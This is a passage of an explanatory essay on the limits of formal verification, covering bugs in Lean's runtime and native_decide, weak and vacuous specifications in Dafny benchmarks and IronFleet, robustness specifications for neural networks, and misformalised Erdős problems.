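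Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that checks a program against its specification. The replacement calculates with exact fractions and rules out all the faults they had found, although they acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain.

### Testing a verified compression library

Programs that language models write raise the same question. In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. They also proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original.

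kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip through fuzzing, which means running a program on enormous numbers of automatically generated inputs. The blogger gave the code to Claude, an AI model, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know about the proofs and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 further test files based on known kinds of attack on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory fault in the verified code.

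A buffer overflow was found in Lean's runtime, the C++ supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them, overwriting the memory beyond. A 156-byte ZIP file that declares a false size is enough to trigger the bug. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and so potentially any Lean program that reads a file in this way.

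The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. This parser requests as much memory as the size written in the file, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes crashes the program. The standard unzip tool first compares the stated size with the actual size of the file. The agents had proved nothing about the parser, so the crash didn't contradict any theorem.

The compression theorem also held up under fuzzing, which found no input for which decompression failed to restore the data. The proof had already ruled out such an input in Lean's logic. The runtime fault is more serious for the first premise, because once a program overwrites memory, nothing guarantees what its verified functions will do next. As kirancodes.me notes, researchers who tested CompCert, a verified C compiler, in 2011 similarly found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified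 optimisation passes.

The clean fuzzing result is partly due to Lean itself. The theorem doesn't cover memory, but Lean's type system prevents many of the errors common in compression software written in C, even in code that nobody has proved anything about. The fuzzing is therefore good evidence that the compiled code is memory-safe, but weaker evidence that the proof is the reason.

### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

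In lean-zip, the runtime could make a program fail even though someone had proved it correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, shows that proof-checking software can also accept an invalid proof. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles took years to prove it. Trail of Bits produced a spurious proof short enough for a screenshot, and Lean 4.33.1 marked it as checked.

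Lean normally evaluates expressions inside its logic, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. To save time, a user can instead use the native_decide command, which compiles the expression, runs it as ordinary machine code and adds the result to the proof as an axiom. This is safe only if the compiled code always gives the same result as evaluation inside the logic.

A proof in Lean about one function that extracts part of a string did not hold for the compiled code. According to Lean's logic, the function returns an empty string when given an extremely large starting position and a length of one byte. The compiled version returned the entire original string. Trail of Bits proved the first result by ordinary evaluation and the second with native_decide, which uses the compiled version. Together, the two proofs implied that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement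 can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation.

The kernel worked correctly, since the steps do follow if the false axiom is assumed. Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 contain the bug.

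### Making the trusted base smaller

None of these failures came from broken hardware. Parallel processors that add numbers in a varying order are working as designed, and the other faults were in software. Ardis and colleagues were therefore right that further proof could remove many of the errors that an abstract proof misses, and McCarthy's guess that machine error is seldom the main problem fits these cases. The proofs' guarantees are still limited, as Fetzer argued, because each proof holds for the running system only if certain other things, called the trusted base, are also correct. People who rely on a proof should know what is in its trusted base, which developers can shrink in several ways.

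One way to guard against errors in a verifier is to separate finding a proof from checking it. A verifier optimised for speed is hard to verify, but it can output its reasoning in a form that a much simpler program can check. That checker may also have errors, but McCarthy argued that a single widely used checker justifies a great deal of human scrutiny. Lean's developers also run a public arena for independently written kernels, the programs that check Lean proofs, including ones in C++, Rust and Lean itself. If two kernels disagree, at least one has a bug. By contrast, Tobler and colleagues' certifier depends on Dafny, a rival to Lean whose trusted base Lean's developers call "vast".

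Marabou, a neural network verifier, produces proofs that a separate checker can examine. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Marabou's built-in checker itself uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have written another checker in Imandra, a language in which they can prove the checker sound, but it is slower because it uses exact arithmetic. Such checkers guard against errors in the verifier, but they do not close the implementation gap, because the proofs they check are still about the network over the real numbers.

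Changing the network's arithmetic can close much of that gap. Whole numbers give the same sum in any order as long as no result is too large to store. Fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an assumed decimal or binary point, behave the same way, and their rounding errors have known limits. Cordeiro and colleagues report that developers often convert networks to 8-bit integers anyway. The verifier must then analyse the converted network, which requires different methods from those for real numbers. Developers who keep floating-point arithmetic can fix the precision and the order of operations, and have the verifier model both.

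Developers can also remove the compiler from the trusted base. SampCert, a verified library that adds random noise to data to protect privacy, is written in Lean, but its developers built their own tool to extract the program that runs. Users must trust this tool instead of Lean's compiler. Amazon uses SampCert in a commercial service, and SampCert's sampler for one common kind of noise is more than twice as fast as that of an established unverified library.

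The easiest precaution is to list a proof's assumptions. Lean has a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on. For the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it prints three standard axioms and a fourth that native_decide added. A second kernel might have accepted the proof, since a kernel checks only what follows from the axioms. But anyone who read the list would have seen that the result also depended on the compiler.

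## How much behaviour a specification rules out

A proof that a running system meets its specification can still establish very little, because a system that does the wrong thing may meet the same specification. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives the example of a function called inc, which is supposed to add 1 to a whole number. Its type in the Haskell language, Int → Int, is a specification that the compiler checks automatically, but it only requires the function to take an integer and return an integer, so a version that subtracts 1 also passes.

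The second premise requires a specification that rules out such systems. One can check whether a specification does this without examining the system, because the answer depends only on the specification.

### The set of allowed outputs

For a specification S with precondition P and postcondition Q, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, define the set of outputs that S allows for an input x:

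A_S(x) = { y : Q(x, y) is true }

They use the size of this set to sort specifications:

- Strong: P covers at least one input, and A_S(x) has exactly one member for every covered input.
- Weak: A_S(x) has more than one member for some covered input.
- Vacuous: P covers no input.
- Infeasible: A_S(x) is empty for some covered input.

A specification is vacuous if every system meets it and infeasible if no system can. These definitions assume that a system always gives the same output for the same input, as a feed-forward network does in exact arithmetic.

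The table applies the definitions to the two earlier specifications of the maximum and to three variants. Its middle column gives the outputs allowed when x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.8.

| Specification | Allowed outputs | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ x1 and y ≥ x2 | 0.8 and everything above it | Weak |
| The same, and y exceeds the larger input by at most 0.01 | 0.8 to 0.81 | Weak |
| y ≥ x1 and y ≥ x2, and y equals x1 or x2 | 0.8 | Strong |
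| y ≥ x1 and y ≥ x2, and y equals x1 | None | Infeasible |
| Any postcondition, with the precondition x1 > x2 and x2 > x1 | Input not covered | Vacuous |

The infeasible version could easily result from a typo. It still allows the right answer when x1 is the larger number, so someone who tested only such inputs would not notice the fault.

A weak specification can exclude almost no behaviour, like the one in the first row, or a great deal, like the one in the second. A system that always outputs 1 meets the first, and so does one that adds its inputs. Any system that meets the second finds the maximum to within 0.01. This excludes both of those systems and Bollig's untidy network, which overshoots by at least 0.06.

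A useful test of a specification is whether a system could meet it while ignoring its input. This is possible if some single output belongs to A_S(x) for every covered x. The output 1 does so in the first row, but no output does in the second, because the output must be at most 0.01 for two zeros and at least 1 for two ones. A specification that can be met this way cannot support a claim of competence on its own. Ruling this out is only a minimum, since a system may use its input and still not do the task.

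### A classifier that is robust at every radius

Robustness, the property that verifiers most often prove of neural networks, does not rule out a classifier that ignores its input. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is robust around every image and for every perturbation size ε, because its answer never changes.

A network always answers "cat" if all the weights in its last layer are zero, the "cat" score has a bias of 1, and every other score has a bias of 0. Even interval bounds can prove this network robust, since each score can take only one value. On a test set with ten equally common classes, it is right 10% of the time, the same as random guessing.

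The network passes because robustness compares two of the system's own outputs with each other, not with the right answer. Some researchers include the right answer in the specification. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes robustness specifications for images as requiring that the network still classify the image correctly despite noise. For a picture of a dog, the network must then output "dog" for every input within ε of the picture. The constant classifier fails this specification on every picture that doesn't show a cat.

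Certified accuracy applies the stricter requirement to a whole test set by counting only images with both a correct label and a proof of robustness. The constant classifier scores 10% on the balanced test set at any ε. It could match the 66.0% that one network reached in the 2026 competition only if about two-thirds of the test images belonged to a single class. If 90% of the images showed cats, always answering "cat" would give a certified accuracy of 90%, so certified accuracy should always be compared with the share of the most common class.

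Including the right answer in the specification also limits how large ε can usefully be. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. A grey image with every value at 0.5 differs from any possible image by at most 0.5 in each pixel. At ε = 0.5 or more, a specification that requires "dog" around one picture and "cat" around another therefore requires both labels for the grey image, which no classifier can satisfy. A classifier can then be certified correct only on images of a single class. Its certified accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common class, and a classifier that always outputs that class already reaches this limit.

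### Vacuity checks

Engineers who verify hardware met a similar problem in model checking, which explores every state a model of a system can reach to test whether a formula about its behaviour over time is true. A typical formula is "every request is eventually followed by a grant". If a mistake in the model prevents it from ever making a request, the formula is true, but the check doesn't show whether a request would be granted.

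A vacuity check looks for formulas that hold and would still hold if they were stronger. For example, in "every request is eventually followed by a grant", replacing "is eventually followed by a grant" with something impossible turns the formula into "there is never a request". If the model checker finds that this is also true, the original formula passed only because no request occurred. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, credit Beer and colleagues with the first efficient algorithm, for a restricted class of formulas, and Kupferman and Vardi with extending the method to more expressive ones.

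This kind of vacuity depends on both the system and the specification, because the formula about requests is informative for a model that makes requests. A specification with an impossible precondition, however, is vacuous for every system. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* notes that it is less clear how to define vacuity for formulas when there is no system to check them against.

A working system usually has many properties that nobody thought to require, so a property that could be stronger is not always a sign of a mistake. Ben-David and Kupferman report in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users value many vacuity results highly but regard others as meaningless.

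### Changing the program

One can also damage the program, rather than strengthen the specification, and see whether it still passes. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) did this to IronFleet in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. IronFleet is a verified system that makes several servers behave like one, so that the service continues if some of them crash. The same request may arrive twice, because networks sometimes duplicate messages and clients resend requests that may have been lost. IronFleet's servers detect duplicates and carry out each request only once.

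The specification did not require the system to detect duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that detection by changing seven lines of code, and the altered system still passed verification. They also combined the specification with that of a simple counter application and proved that the combination allowed a single operation to leave the counter at any value.

IronFleet's developers said they had known that the specification did not guarantee that each request is carried out exactly once. They did not consider this a bug because, as they understood it, the consistency property they had set out to prove did not include that guarantee, and the application running on the servers could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect such a library to provide the guarantee and would return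 wrong results without it.

In Chapar, another of the three systems they studied, they found a check that excluded nothing. A client program reads a post and, if the post says "Uploaded", reads the photo that should go with it. The program was supposed to report a fault if the photo was missing, but it tested whether the post was empty instead. It ran this test only if the post said "Uploaded", so the test could never report a fault.

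The proofs still had value despite these faults. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for errors in how the three systems carried out their protocols, the rules by which servers coordinate, and found none. Users of four comparable unverified systems had reported 12 such errors over one year. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) stresses that the study found no faults in the original protocols either, and says the bugs the study did find were in the formal specifications and proofs. That description fits IronFleet's missing requirement, but 11 of the study's 16 bugs were in the layer that connects verified code to the network and disk.

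Fonseca and colleagues also automated the search with a tool that disables random pieces of code and reruns the verifier. For three IronFleet functions, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that removed duplicate detection and still passed verification. Software engineers call such altered programs mutants and have long used them to check whether a set of tests would catch mistakes.

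A mutant can survive verification because the change made no difference to the outputs, so its survival does not prove that the specification is weak. For example, the networks x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) and x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1) both compute the maximum of x1 and x2. Many tools nevertheless measure a specification's strength by the share of mutants that fail verification. Silva and colleagues tried this measure on 324 specifications that their own search could not settle, counting a specification as strong only if no mutant survived. It misclassified 61 of the 72 strong specifications as weak because harmless mutants survived, and 21 weak ones as strong because no mutant survived.

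To show that a specification is weak, one needs a mutant that verifies and an input x on which it and the original program give different outputs, since both outputs then belong to A_S(x). Silva and colleagues built a tool, also called DafnyCert, that searches for such mutants and inputs for Dafny programs. Each mutant and its input form a certificate of weakness that anyone can check by verifying both programs and running them on that input.

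In one of their examples, a program takes the heights of a ladder's existing rungs and the longest step a person can take, and should return the smallest number of rungs to add so that the person can reach the top. The benchmark labelled the program's specification strong, but its postcondition requires only that the result is not negative. DafnyCert replaced the whole program with one line that returns 0, and the replacement verified. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the original program returns 462.

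### Proving that only one output is allowed

A failed search for a surviving mutant does not show that a specification is strong. To prove strength, Silva and colleagues use what they call a harness, adapted from a check in the benchmark VeriEquivBench. It makes two copies of the same input, runs the program on each, and asks the verifier to prove that the results are equal. This would be trivial if the verifier could look inside the program. Dafny, however, reasons about a call using only the called program's specification. It therefore has to prove

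if Q(x, y) and Q(x, y′), then y = y′

for every covered input x and all outputs y and y′.

If two outputs y and y′ both meet the strong specification of the maximum for the same inputs, they are equal. Since y is at least as large as both inputs and y′ is one of them, y ≥ y′. The same argument with y and y′ exchanged gives y′ ≥ y. The proof fails for the weak specification, which allows both 0.8 and 0.9 for inputs 0.3 and 0.8.

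The harness shows only that A_S(x) has at most one member, so infeasible and vacuous specifications would also pass. Infeasibility is ruled out because the original program meets the specification, so every covered input has at least one allowed output. To check for vacuity, the tool adds a false statement to the end of the harness and has Dafny try to prove it. If Dafny succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other and the tool rejects the certificate. If Dafny fails, there may still be a contradiction that it missed, so Silva and colleagues have to assume that the preconditions of their strong specifications cover some input.

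The harness, too, sometimes needs extra proof before Dafny can verify it. One program returns the sums of neighbouring numbers in a list, and its specification fixes the length of the result and every element. Dafny did not infer that any two results meeting this specification must be the same list, so the automatic harness failed to verify. It verified only with a few extra lines of proof, which DafnyCert cannot generate.

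### How common weak specifications are

Silva and colleagues applied both techniques to 3,910 verified Dafny methods (procedures) from two public benchmarks, Dafny-Synthesis and VeriEquivBench. Language models wrote the programs in both benchmarks. Human annotators labelled the Dafny-Synthesis specifications as strong or weak, while the VeriEquivBench labels came from the steps a language model used to generate them.

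| Benchmark | Methods | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEquivBench | 3,692 | 420 | 3,272 |
| Dafny-Synthesis | 218 | 167 | 51 |
| Total | 3,910 | 587 | 3,323 |

DafnyCert produced 3,570 of the certificates automatically. Silva and colleagues wrote four by hand, and an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 5 produced the other 336 for about $90. Nobody has to trust the agent, because every certificate had to pass the same checks in Dafny and a separate validator.

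In total, 85% of the specifications are weak. That figure probably overstates how common weak specifications are elsewhere, because VeriEquivBench includes specifications meant to be weak, and Silva and colleagues left out 2,612 methods that Dafny could not verify. These may well have had stronger specifications, since programs with demanding specifications are harder to verify. The programs are also short exercises, not industrial code.

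Most of these weak specifications allow much more than a slight variation in the output. Silva and colleagues tried every kind of mutation they had on a random sample of 491 VeriEquivBench methods. One kind replaces the entire program with default outputs, such as the 0 in the ladder example. This mutation alone produced certificates for 69% of the 431 weak specifications in the sample. So for about 60% of all the sampled methods, a program that ignores its input passes verification and gives a wrong or at least different answer on some input.

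The benchmarks' own labels for specification strength were often wrong. In the VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (70.2%) were weak. Human judgement was more reliable, with 19 such errors among the 218 methods in Dafny-Synthesis. VeriEquivBench also had 88 single-method specifications labelled weak that were strong. Silva and colleagues compared ten of these with their task descriptions and found that all ten matched. VeriEquivBench's labels recorded which step of the process had produced a specification, and in five of the ten cases the version labelled strong had no postcondition.

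A certificate of strength shows that a specification allows only one behaviour, which may still be the wrong one. In Dafny-Synthesis, the annotators had labelled one specification weak, but DafnyCert proved it strong. The only behaviour the specification allowed differed from the one the task described.

### Specifications that are weak on purpose

A specification may be weak for good reason. Computer Things notes that a stronger property may be too hard to prove or to express in logic. Leaving some behaviour open can also be the better choice. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes a trade-off between how abstract a specification is and how much detail it gives about the system, and observes that methods which expect specifications to fix a system's exact behaviour favour detail.

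Safety properties are the clearest case of specifications that can leave much behaviour open, because they need only exclude every output that would cause the harm in question. One ACAS Xu specification requires that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. It allows the other four advisories, which is enough if the aim is only to exclude a dangerous one. A proof that 42 networks meet it is a real safety result.

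The same proof is very weak evidence that the networks can avoid a collision, since a network that always advised "weak left" would also meet the specification. Each additional specification can rule out some systems that the others allow. For example, that constant network would pass the ACAS Xu property that forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large, but it would fail the one that requires "strong right" when a near intruder approaches from the left.

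Meeting a weak specification is not evidence of incompetence either. The original ladder program calculated the rungs, and IronFleet's servers removed duplicate requests, although their specifications did not require them to. The proofs did not show whether the programs had these abilities, and finding out required reading the code or running it.

When a task has several right answers, even a complete specification is weak. For example, if a program may return any position where a number occurs in a list, the specification should allow all such positions. Silva and colleagues therefore treat a certificate of weakness as proof of a defect only when the task has a single right answer.

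For other tasks, it is hard to say which answers are right. Chaudhary and colleagues consider neural networks that choose the quality at which to stream the next few seconds of a video. Even an expert who knew the state of the connection would struggle to call most choices incorrect. They therefore derive specifications from older, well-tested algorithms for the same job. For a region of similar conditions, the specification allows any choice that at least one of the older algorithms made there. They use only regions where this rules out at least one choice, and they limit how many choices each specification may allow.

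The resulting specifications are weak by design, but they may still support a claim about competence. If the older algorithms choose only low quality on slow connections and only high quality on fast ones, a network has to respond to the connection to pass. But if one middling quality is allowed on every connection, a network that always chooses it will also pass.

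## Whether a specification says what was meant

The third premise is about fidelity, which is how closely a specification matches what its author or user meant. Even a specification that allows exactly one output for each input can allow the wrong one. A verifier cannot measure fidelity because it receives only the system and the formula, so someone has to compare the formula with an intention that nobody has written in logic.

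### Smith's argument

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar signals were bouncing off the rising moon. Threat assessors doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that a proof that the system was correct could not have prevented the false alarm.

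Programmers begin with a model of the problem, a simplified picture that leaves out some details. They write both the program and the specification in terms of this model. A proof shows that any system that follows the program satisfies the specification, so it relates two descriptions based on the same model. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" and to stop using the word "correctness". Neither the proof nor model theory, the branch of logic that studies how descriptions correspond to models, covers how the model relates to the world. If the designers of the warning system had never thought of the moon, they would have left it out of both the model and the specification, and a program that reported the moon as missiles could have satisfied the specification.

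Even a specification for simple arithmetic can fail to capture what its author meant. Smith imagines a program that splits a number C into two factors, A and B, with the specification that A × B = C. Someone proves that the program meets the specification, runs the program on 14, and gets 1 and 14. If the specification also requires that neither factor is 1, it still allows −1 and −14. Requiring whole numbers greater than 1 would exclude that answer, but then no output could meet the specification for a prime number such as 13.

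For physical objects, there is no obvious end to such repairs. A buyer who specifies a refrigerator's temperature, power consumption, price and volume might receive a cold plastic bag, or a machine that flings objects at whoever opens the door. The specification can also be too strict, since a good refrigerator will fail the temperature requirement if its owner runs a toaster inside it. Contracts between people work because both sides use common sense to fill in what the text omits.

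Smith also asked whose intention should count. The public may want peace, the president a strong defence, and the technician a program that distinguishes two volts from four. A program that does what the technician intended may still not do what the public or the president wanted.

### Ladkin's reply

In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin agreed that a program proved to meet its specification may not do what people intended, and thought almost everyone in software engineering accepted this. He objected to Smith's conclusion that this is true of every system. Smith had claimed that all abstraction distorts its subject to some degree, and Ladkin replied that leaving something out need not distort what remains. A scale model of an aeroplane differs from the real one in size and weight, so engineers have to know which results carry over, but counting five oranges in a bowl ignores their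 colour without implying anything false about them.

Ladkin added an argument based on Berkeley's criticism of Locke. On a common reading, Locke thought that people perceive only their ideas of objects, and Berkeley objected that they could then never know whether the ideas resemble the objects. Similarly, nobody can judge a model without some access to the thing it models, and anyone with that access may be able to describe the thing directly in the specification. He concluded that people can check some specifications against what they describe, especially those of purely mathematical tasks such as finding a greatest common divisor.

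This reply works for the maximum of two numbers, where the strong specification describes the maximum itself. It does not work for the missile warning, and Ladkin conceded that for such systems nobody may be able to establish precisely whether the requirements match the users' intentions. Those systems matter a great deal in practice. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in a column quoted by egdaylight, attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. The argument from Berkeley is also limited because access to a thing does not supply a formula for it. For example, people easily recognise a handwritten 3 but cannot write down what makes it a 3.

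### Distance as a substitute for a definition

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, stores each image as 784 brightness values. To specify that a classifier recognises a 3, one would need a formula that is true of a list of 784 values exactly when people would read the image as a 3. But 3s vary in slant, thickness, position and style, and the only standard for what counts as one is human judgement. Writing "the classifier's answer equals the human label" does not help, because a verifier cannot calculate the human label of an image nobody has seen.

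A robustness specification requires the same label for every image in a ball, the set of all images within ε of an image that people have labelled. This avoids having to define what a 3 looks like, because it replaces that hard question with one about distance, which a verifier can handle. The replacement is faithful only if people would still read every image in the ball around a 3 as a 3, and the verifier does not test that assumption.

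### Certified digits that changed their meaning

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They examined a network with 87% certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.4. A change of that size can raise a background pixel from 0 to 0.4 or lower a stroke pixel from 1 to 0.6, which is enough to draw a faint new stroke and fade an old one.

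The researchers looked for "invariance-based adversarial examples", images altered so that people label them differently but the network does not. For each of 100 test images, a program searched for the closest digit of a different class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in a pixel editor that enforced a limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. On 98 of 100 unaltered images, every person gave the same answer.

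| Images within 0.4 of the original | At least 70% of people agreed on a new label | Certified network agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the program | 37% | 63% |
| Made by hand | 88% | 12% |

The paper's introduction gives the 63% figure as 60%. On the images made by the program, the network kept the original label 96% of the time, much as it was certified to. On the images made by hand, its labels matched people's about as often as random guesses among ten digits would.

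The proof was valid, but the specification required the original label for images that people now read as another digit. A classifier that agreed with people about those images would have failed verification. Such a specification penalises the competence it was meant to measure, which is worse than not requiring it.

Tramèr and colleagues also compared networks on the program's images whose human label had changed. A network with no special training for robustness agreed with people on 51% of them. One robust network had 60% accuracy in earlier tests against changes of up to 0.4, but agreed with people on only 8%. When the researchers trained networks to resist progressively larger changes, agreement with people fell.

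A network can become too robust and still score well because MNIST's images are unusually uniform, with centred and straightened digits, so crude features predict the label. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and changes of 0.4 do not remove that signal. A network that relies on such features can do well on the test images and be easy to certify without using the shapes people read. Training on shifted and rotated digits brought the networks closer to human judgement, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

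The researchers designed the images to change the label, so these percentages do not estimate errors in ordinary use. MNIST was the only image task on which anyone had achieved robustness at such large radii. The 2026 verification competition used radii of 2/255 and 8/255 for networks trained to be certifiable on small colour images, whereas a radius of 0.4 is 102/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments in which a patterned change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on small colour images. Current radii are smaller than these, so most specifications that use them probably require the right label.

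### Why a better distance is hard to find

A distance that matched human perception might avoid the problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to images with the same label than to images with a different one. Pixel distance is not aligned, because a 3 shifted slightly to the left can be further from the original 3 than a copy with a few strokes redrawn to make it a 5.

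Constructing an aligned distance is provably as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance and one labelled example of each digit, one can classify a new image by giving it the label of the nearest example. If the new image is a 3, alignment guarantees that the example of a 3 is nearer than the other nine, so the answer is always right. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one can define an aligned distance as 0 between two images with the same label and 1 between two images with different labels.

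Bollig remarked that anyone who could define a dog mathematically would probably not need a network to recognise one. The lemma proves this for definitions based on distance. Someone with an aligned distance and ten labelled examples would already have a perfect digit classifier, and could use it instead of the network.

The lemma allows specifications that are faithful but narrow, since a small enough ball around a clear 3 may contain only 3s. With a misaligned distance, however, no single radius is both safe and complete. Suppose the nearest image that people label differently lies at distance 0.3, and another genuine 3 lies at distance 0.5. Any radius large enough to include the second 3 also includes the image that people label differently. Finding the largest safe radius also requires human labels, because it depends on where people's answers change.

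### The embedding gap

Most requirements are about the quantities in a problem, which an engineer thinks of in units such as feet and degrees, but the network receives a vector of rescaled numbers. Verification researchers call this difference the embedding gap.

Suppose a collision-avoidance requirement covers aircraft at least 50,000 feet away. The engineer writing the specification believes that the software subtracts 20,000 from the distance and divides the result by 60,000, so the precondition is that the first input is at least 0.5. If the software actually divides by 80,000, an input of 0.5 represents 60,000 feet. The proof about the network is still valid, but it doesn't cover aircraft between 50,000 and 60,000 feet away. The engineer can prevent such errors by writing the requirement in feet and having a program calculate the network's inputs with the same conversion as the deployed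 software.

Nobody can write down how to convert a requirement about the world into one about a camera's pixels. A requirement to brake for any pedestrian within 20 metres concerns people and distances, but the network receives pixels that also depend on clothing, weather and light. Converting the requirement would mean describing every array of pixels that such a scene could produce. This is the same problem as defining a 3 in pixels, on a larger scale.

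A specification for language can also differ from what was meant. In the competition's sentence benchmark, the box around the points for a sentence and its paraphrases may leave out other paraphrases. It may also contain the point for a sentence with a different meaning. The specification would then require the wrong answer for that sentence, just as the ball around a 3 can require the wrong label for a 5.

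### Specification networks

A second network can supply the missing definition. Let f be the network that controls the brakes, and let g be a specification network trained to recognise pedestrians. The requirement becomes:

for every image x, if g(x) = "pedestrian", then f(x) = "brake".

Both networks are mathematical functions, so a verifier can combine them into one larger network and search for an image that violates the rule. Unlike a ball around a labelled image, the rule covers images far from any that people have labelled.

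If the specification for a network f uses a second network, g, to recognise pedestrians, then "pedestrian" means whatever g classifies as one. If g fails to detect people in wheelchairs, f can ignore them and still meet the specification. If g never answers "pedestrian", the specification is vacuous. Counterexamples are also hard to interpret, because the verifier may return a strange image on which g is wrong rather than f. Agreement between the two networks is weak evidence if they learned from the same data, since both could have learned the same shortcut, such as counting bright pixels to recognise an 8.

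When a network g serves as the specification for another network f, people still have to check that g matches what they meant. Checking g against a third network would raise the same question about that network, so at some point people have to compare a network's answers with their own judgement. The method is most useful when g is easier to check than f, perhaps because g's task is simpler or because people have already tested g on far more images.

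### An Erdős problem with a trivial answer

Formal statements can miss what was meant even in mathematics, because mathematicians often leave conditions unstated and expect readers to supply them. This is a difficulty for Ladkin, whose position should be easier to defend in mathematics, where requirements need no model of the physical world. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean, nearly half of them from problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its contributors had corrected 291 misformalisations, formal statements that did not capture the intended ones.

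Erdős Problem 918 is about infinite graphs. A graph is a set of points, some joined in pairs, and the number of colours it needs is the smallest number that can give joined points different colours. The three smallest infinite sizes are ℵ0 (the size of the set of whole numbers), ℵ1 and ℵ2. The problem asks whether a graph with ℵ2 points can need ℵ2 colours although every part of it with ℵ1 points needs at most ℵ0. Erdős and a co-author included "at most" in a 1968 paper, but Erdős omitted it from another in 1969. A draft Lean version required exactly ℵ0 colours.

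AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, found a trivial solution to the draft, which required every part with ℵ1 points to need exactly ℵ0 colours instead of at most ℵ0. The exact version is impossible. If a part with ℵ1 points is coloured with ℵ0 colours, some colour must cover ℵ1 points, because ℵ0 colours covering at most ℵ0 points each would cover only ℵ0 points in total. Points of the same colour are never joined, so these ℵ1 points form a part that needs only one colour. Restoring "at most" removes this easy answer, since one colour is within that limit.

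AlphaProof had solved the problem it was given, so its solution exposed a fault in the statement, not in the prover. The solution also gave no evidence that AlphaProof could solve the problem Erdős had meant. The mathematician Baez mentions another case, where the AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof of Problem 480 by exploiting a formalisation error.

### When the source is ambiguous

A Lean statement can match its source even when it is uncertain what the source's author meant. In November 2025 Aristotle proved a version of Problem 124. The Lean statement had at first included an unintended extra condition, but the proof did not use it. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, confirmed in an online discussion that the proof answered a question Erdős had asked (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*, begun by Nguyễn, 2025). But Erdős had published two versions, and Aristotle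 had proved the easier one. Bloom suggested that Erdős, who is no longer alive to ask, might have meant the harder version and written it down wrongly, though Bloom called this pure speculation.

Such ambiguities make successes hard to count. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) discuss an AI agent that resolved nine of 353 formal statements drawn from Erdős's problems. The nine statements came from seven problems, and they consider only four of those problems unambiguously resolved. The answer to Problem 741 depends on the meaning of "density", roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. This share may never settle on a single value as one counts further, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density. The agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density is still open.

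### Checking a statement against its intention

Of the 291 errors in the Lean collection, 252 (87%) were mistranslations of a clear source. Another 23 came from conventions that the source left unstated, and 16 from errors in the source. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every new statement, often using language models to compare it with the original text.

Reviewers can overlook a faulty definition that looks natural, so contributors also write small test statements with known answers. One definition was meant to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. It required an odd coefficient for every power of x. But Lean assigns the coefficient 0 to every power above the polynomial's degree, and 0 is even, so no polynomial could satisfy the definition. Trying to prove that 1 + x satisfies it would have exposed the mistake.

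Another check is to run automated provers on each statement and its negation. People then inspect the results, most of which reveal misformalisations. This finds errors that make a statement easy to prove or refute, as in Problem 918, but it can miss a misformalised statement that is still hard to prove or refute.

These methods can miss errors. An audit of 100 solved problems, textbook results and supporting statements from a fixed version of the collection found that at least 14 did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems and at least as hard as intended. Four were impossible to prove as written, so even a perfect prover could prove at most 96% of the sample. The remaining three were weaker than intended, so a prover might have received credit for them without solving the original problem.

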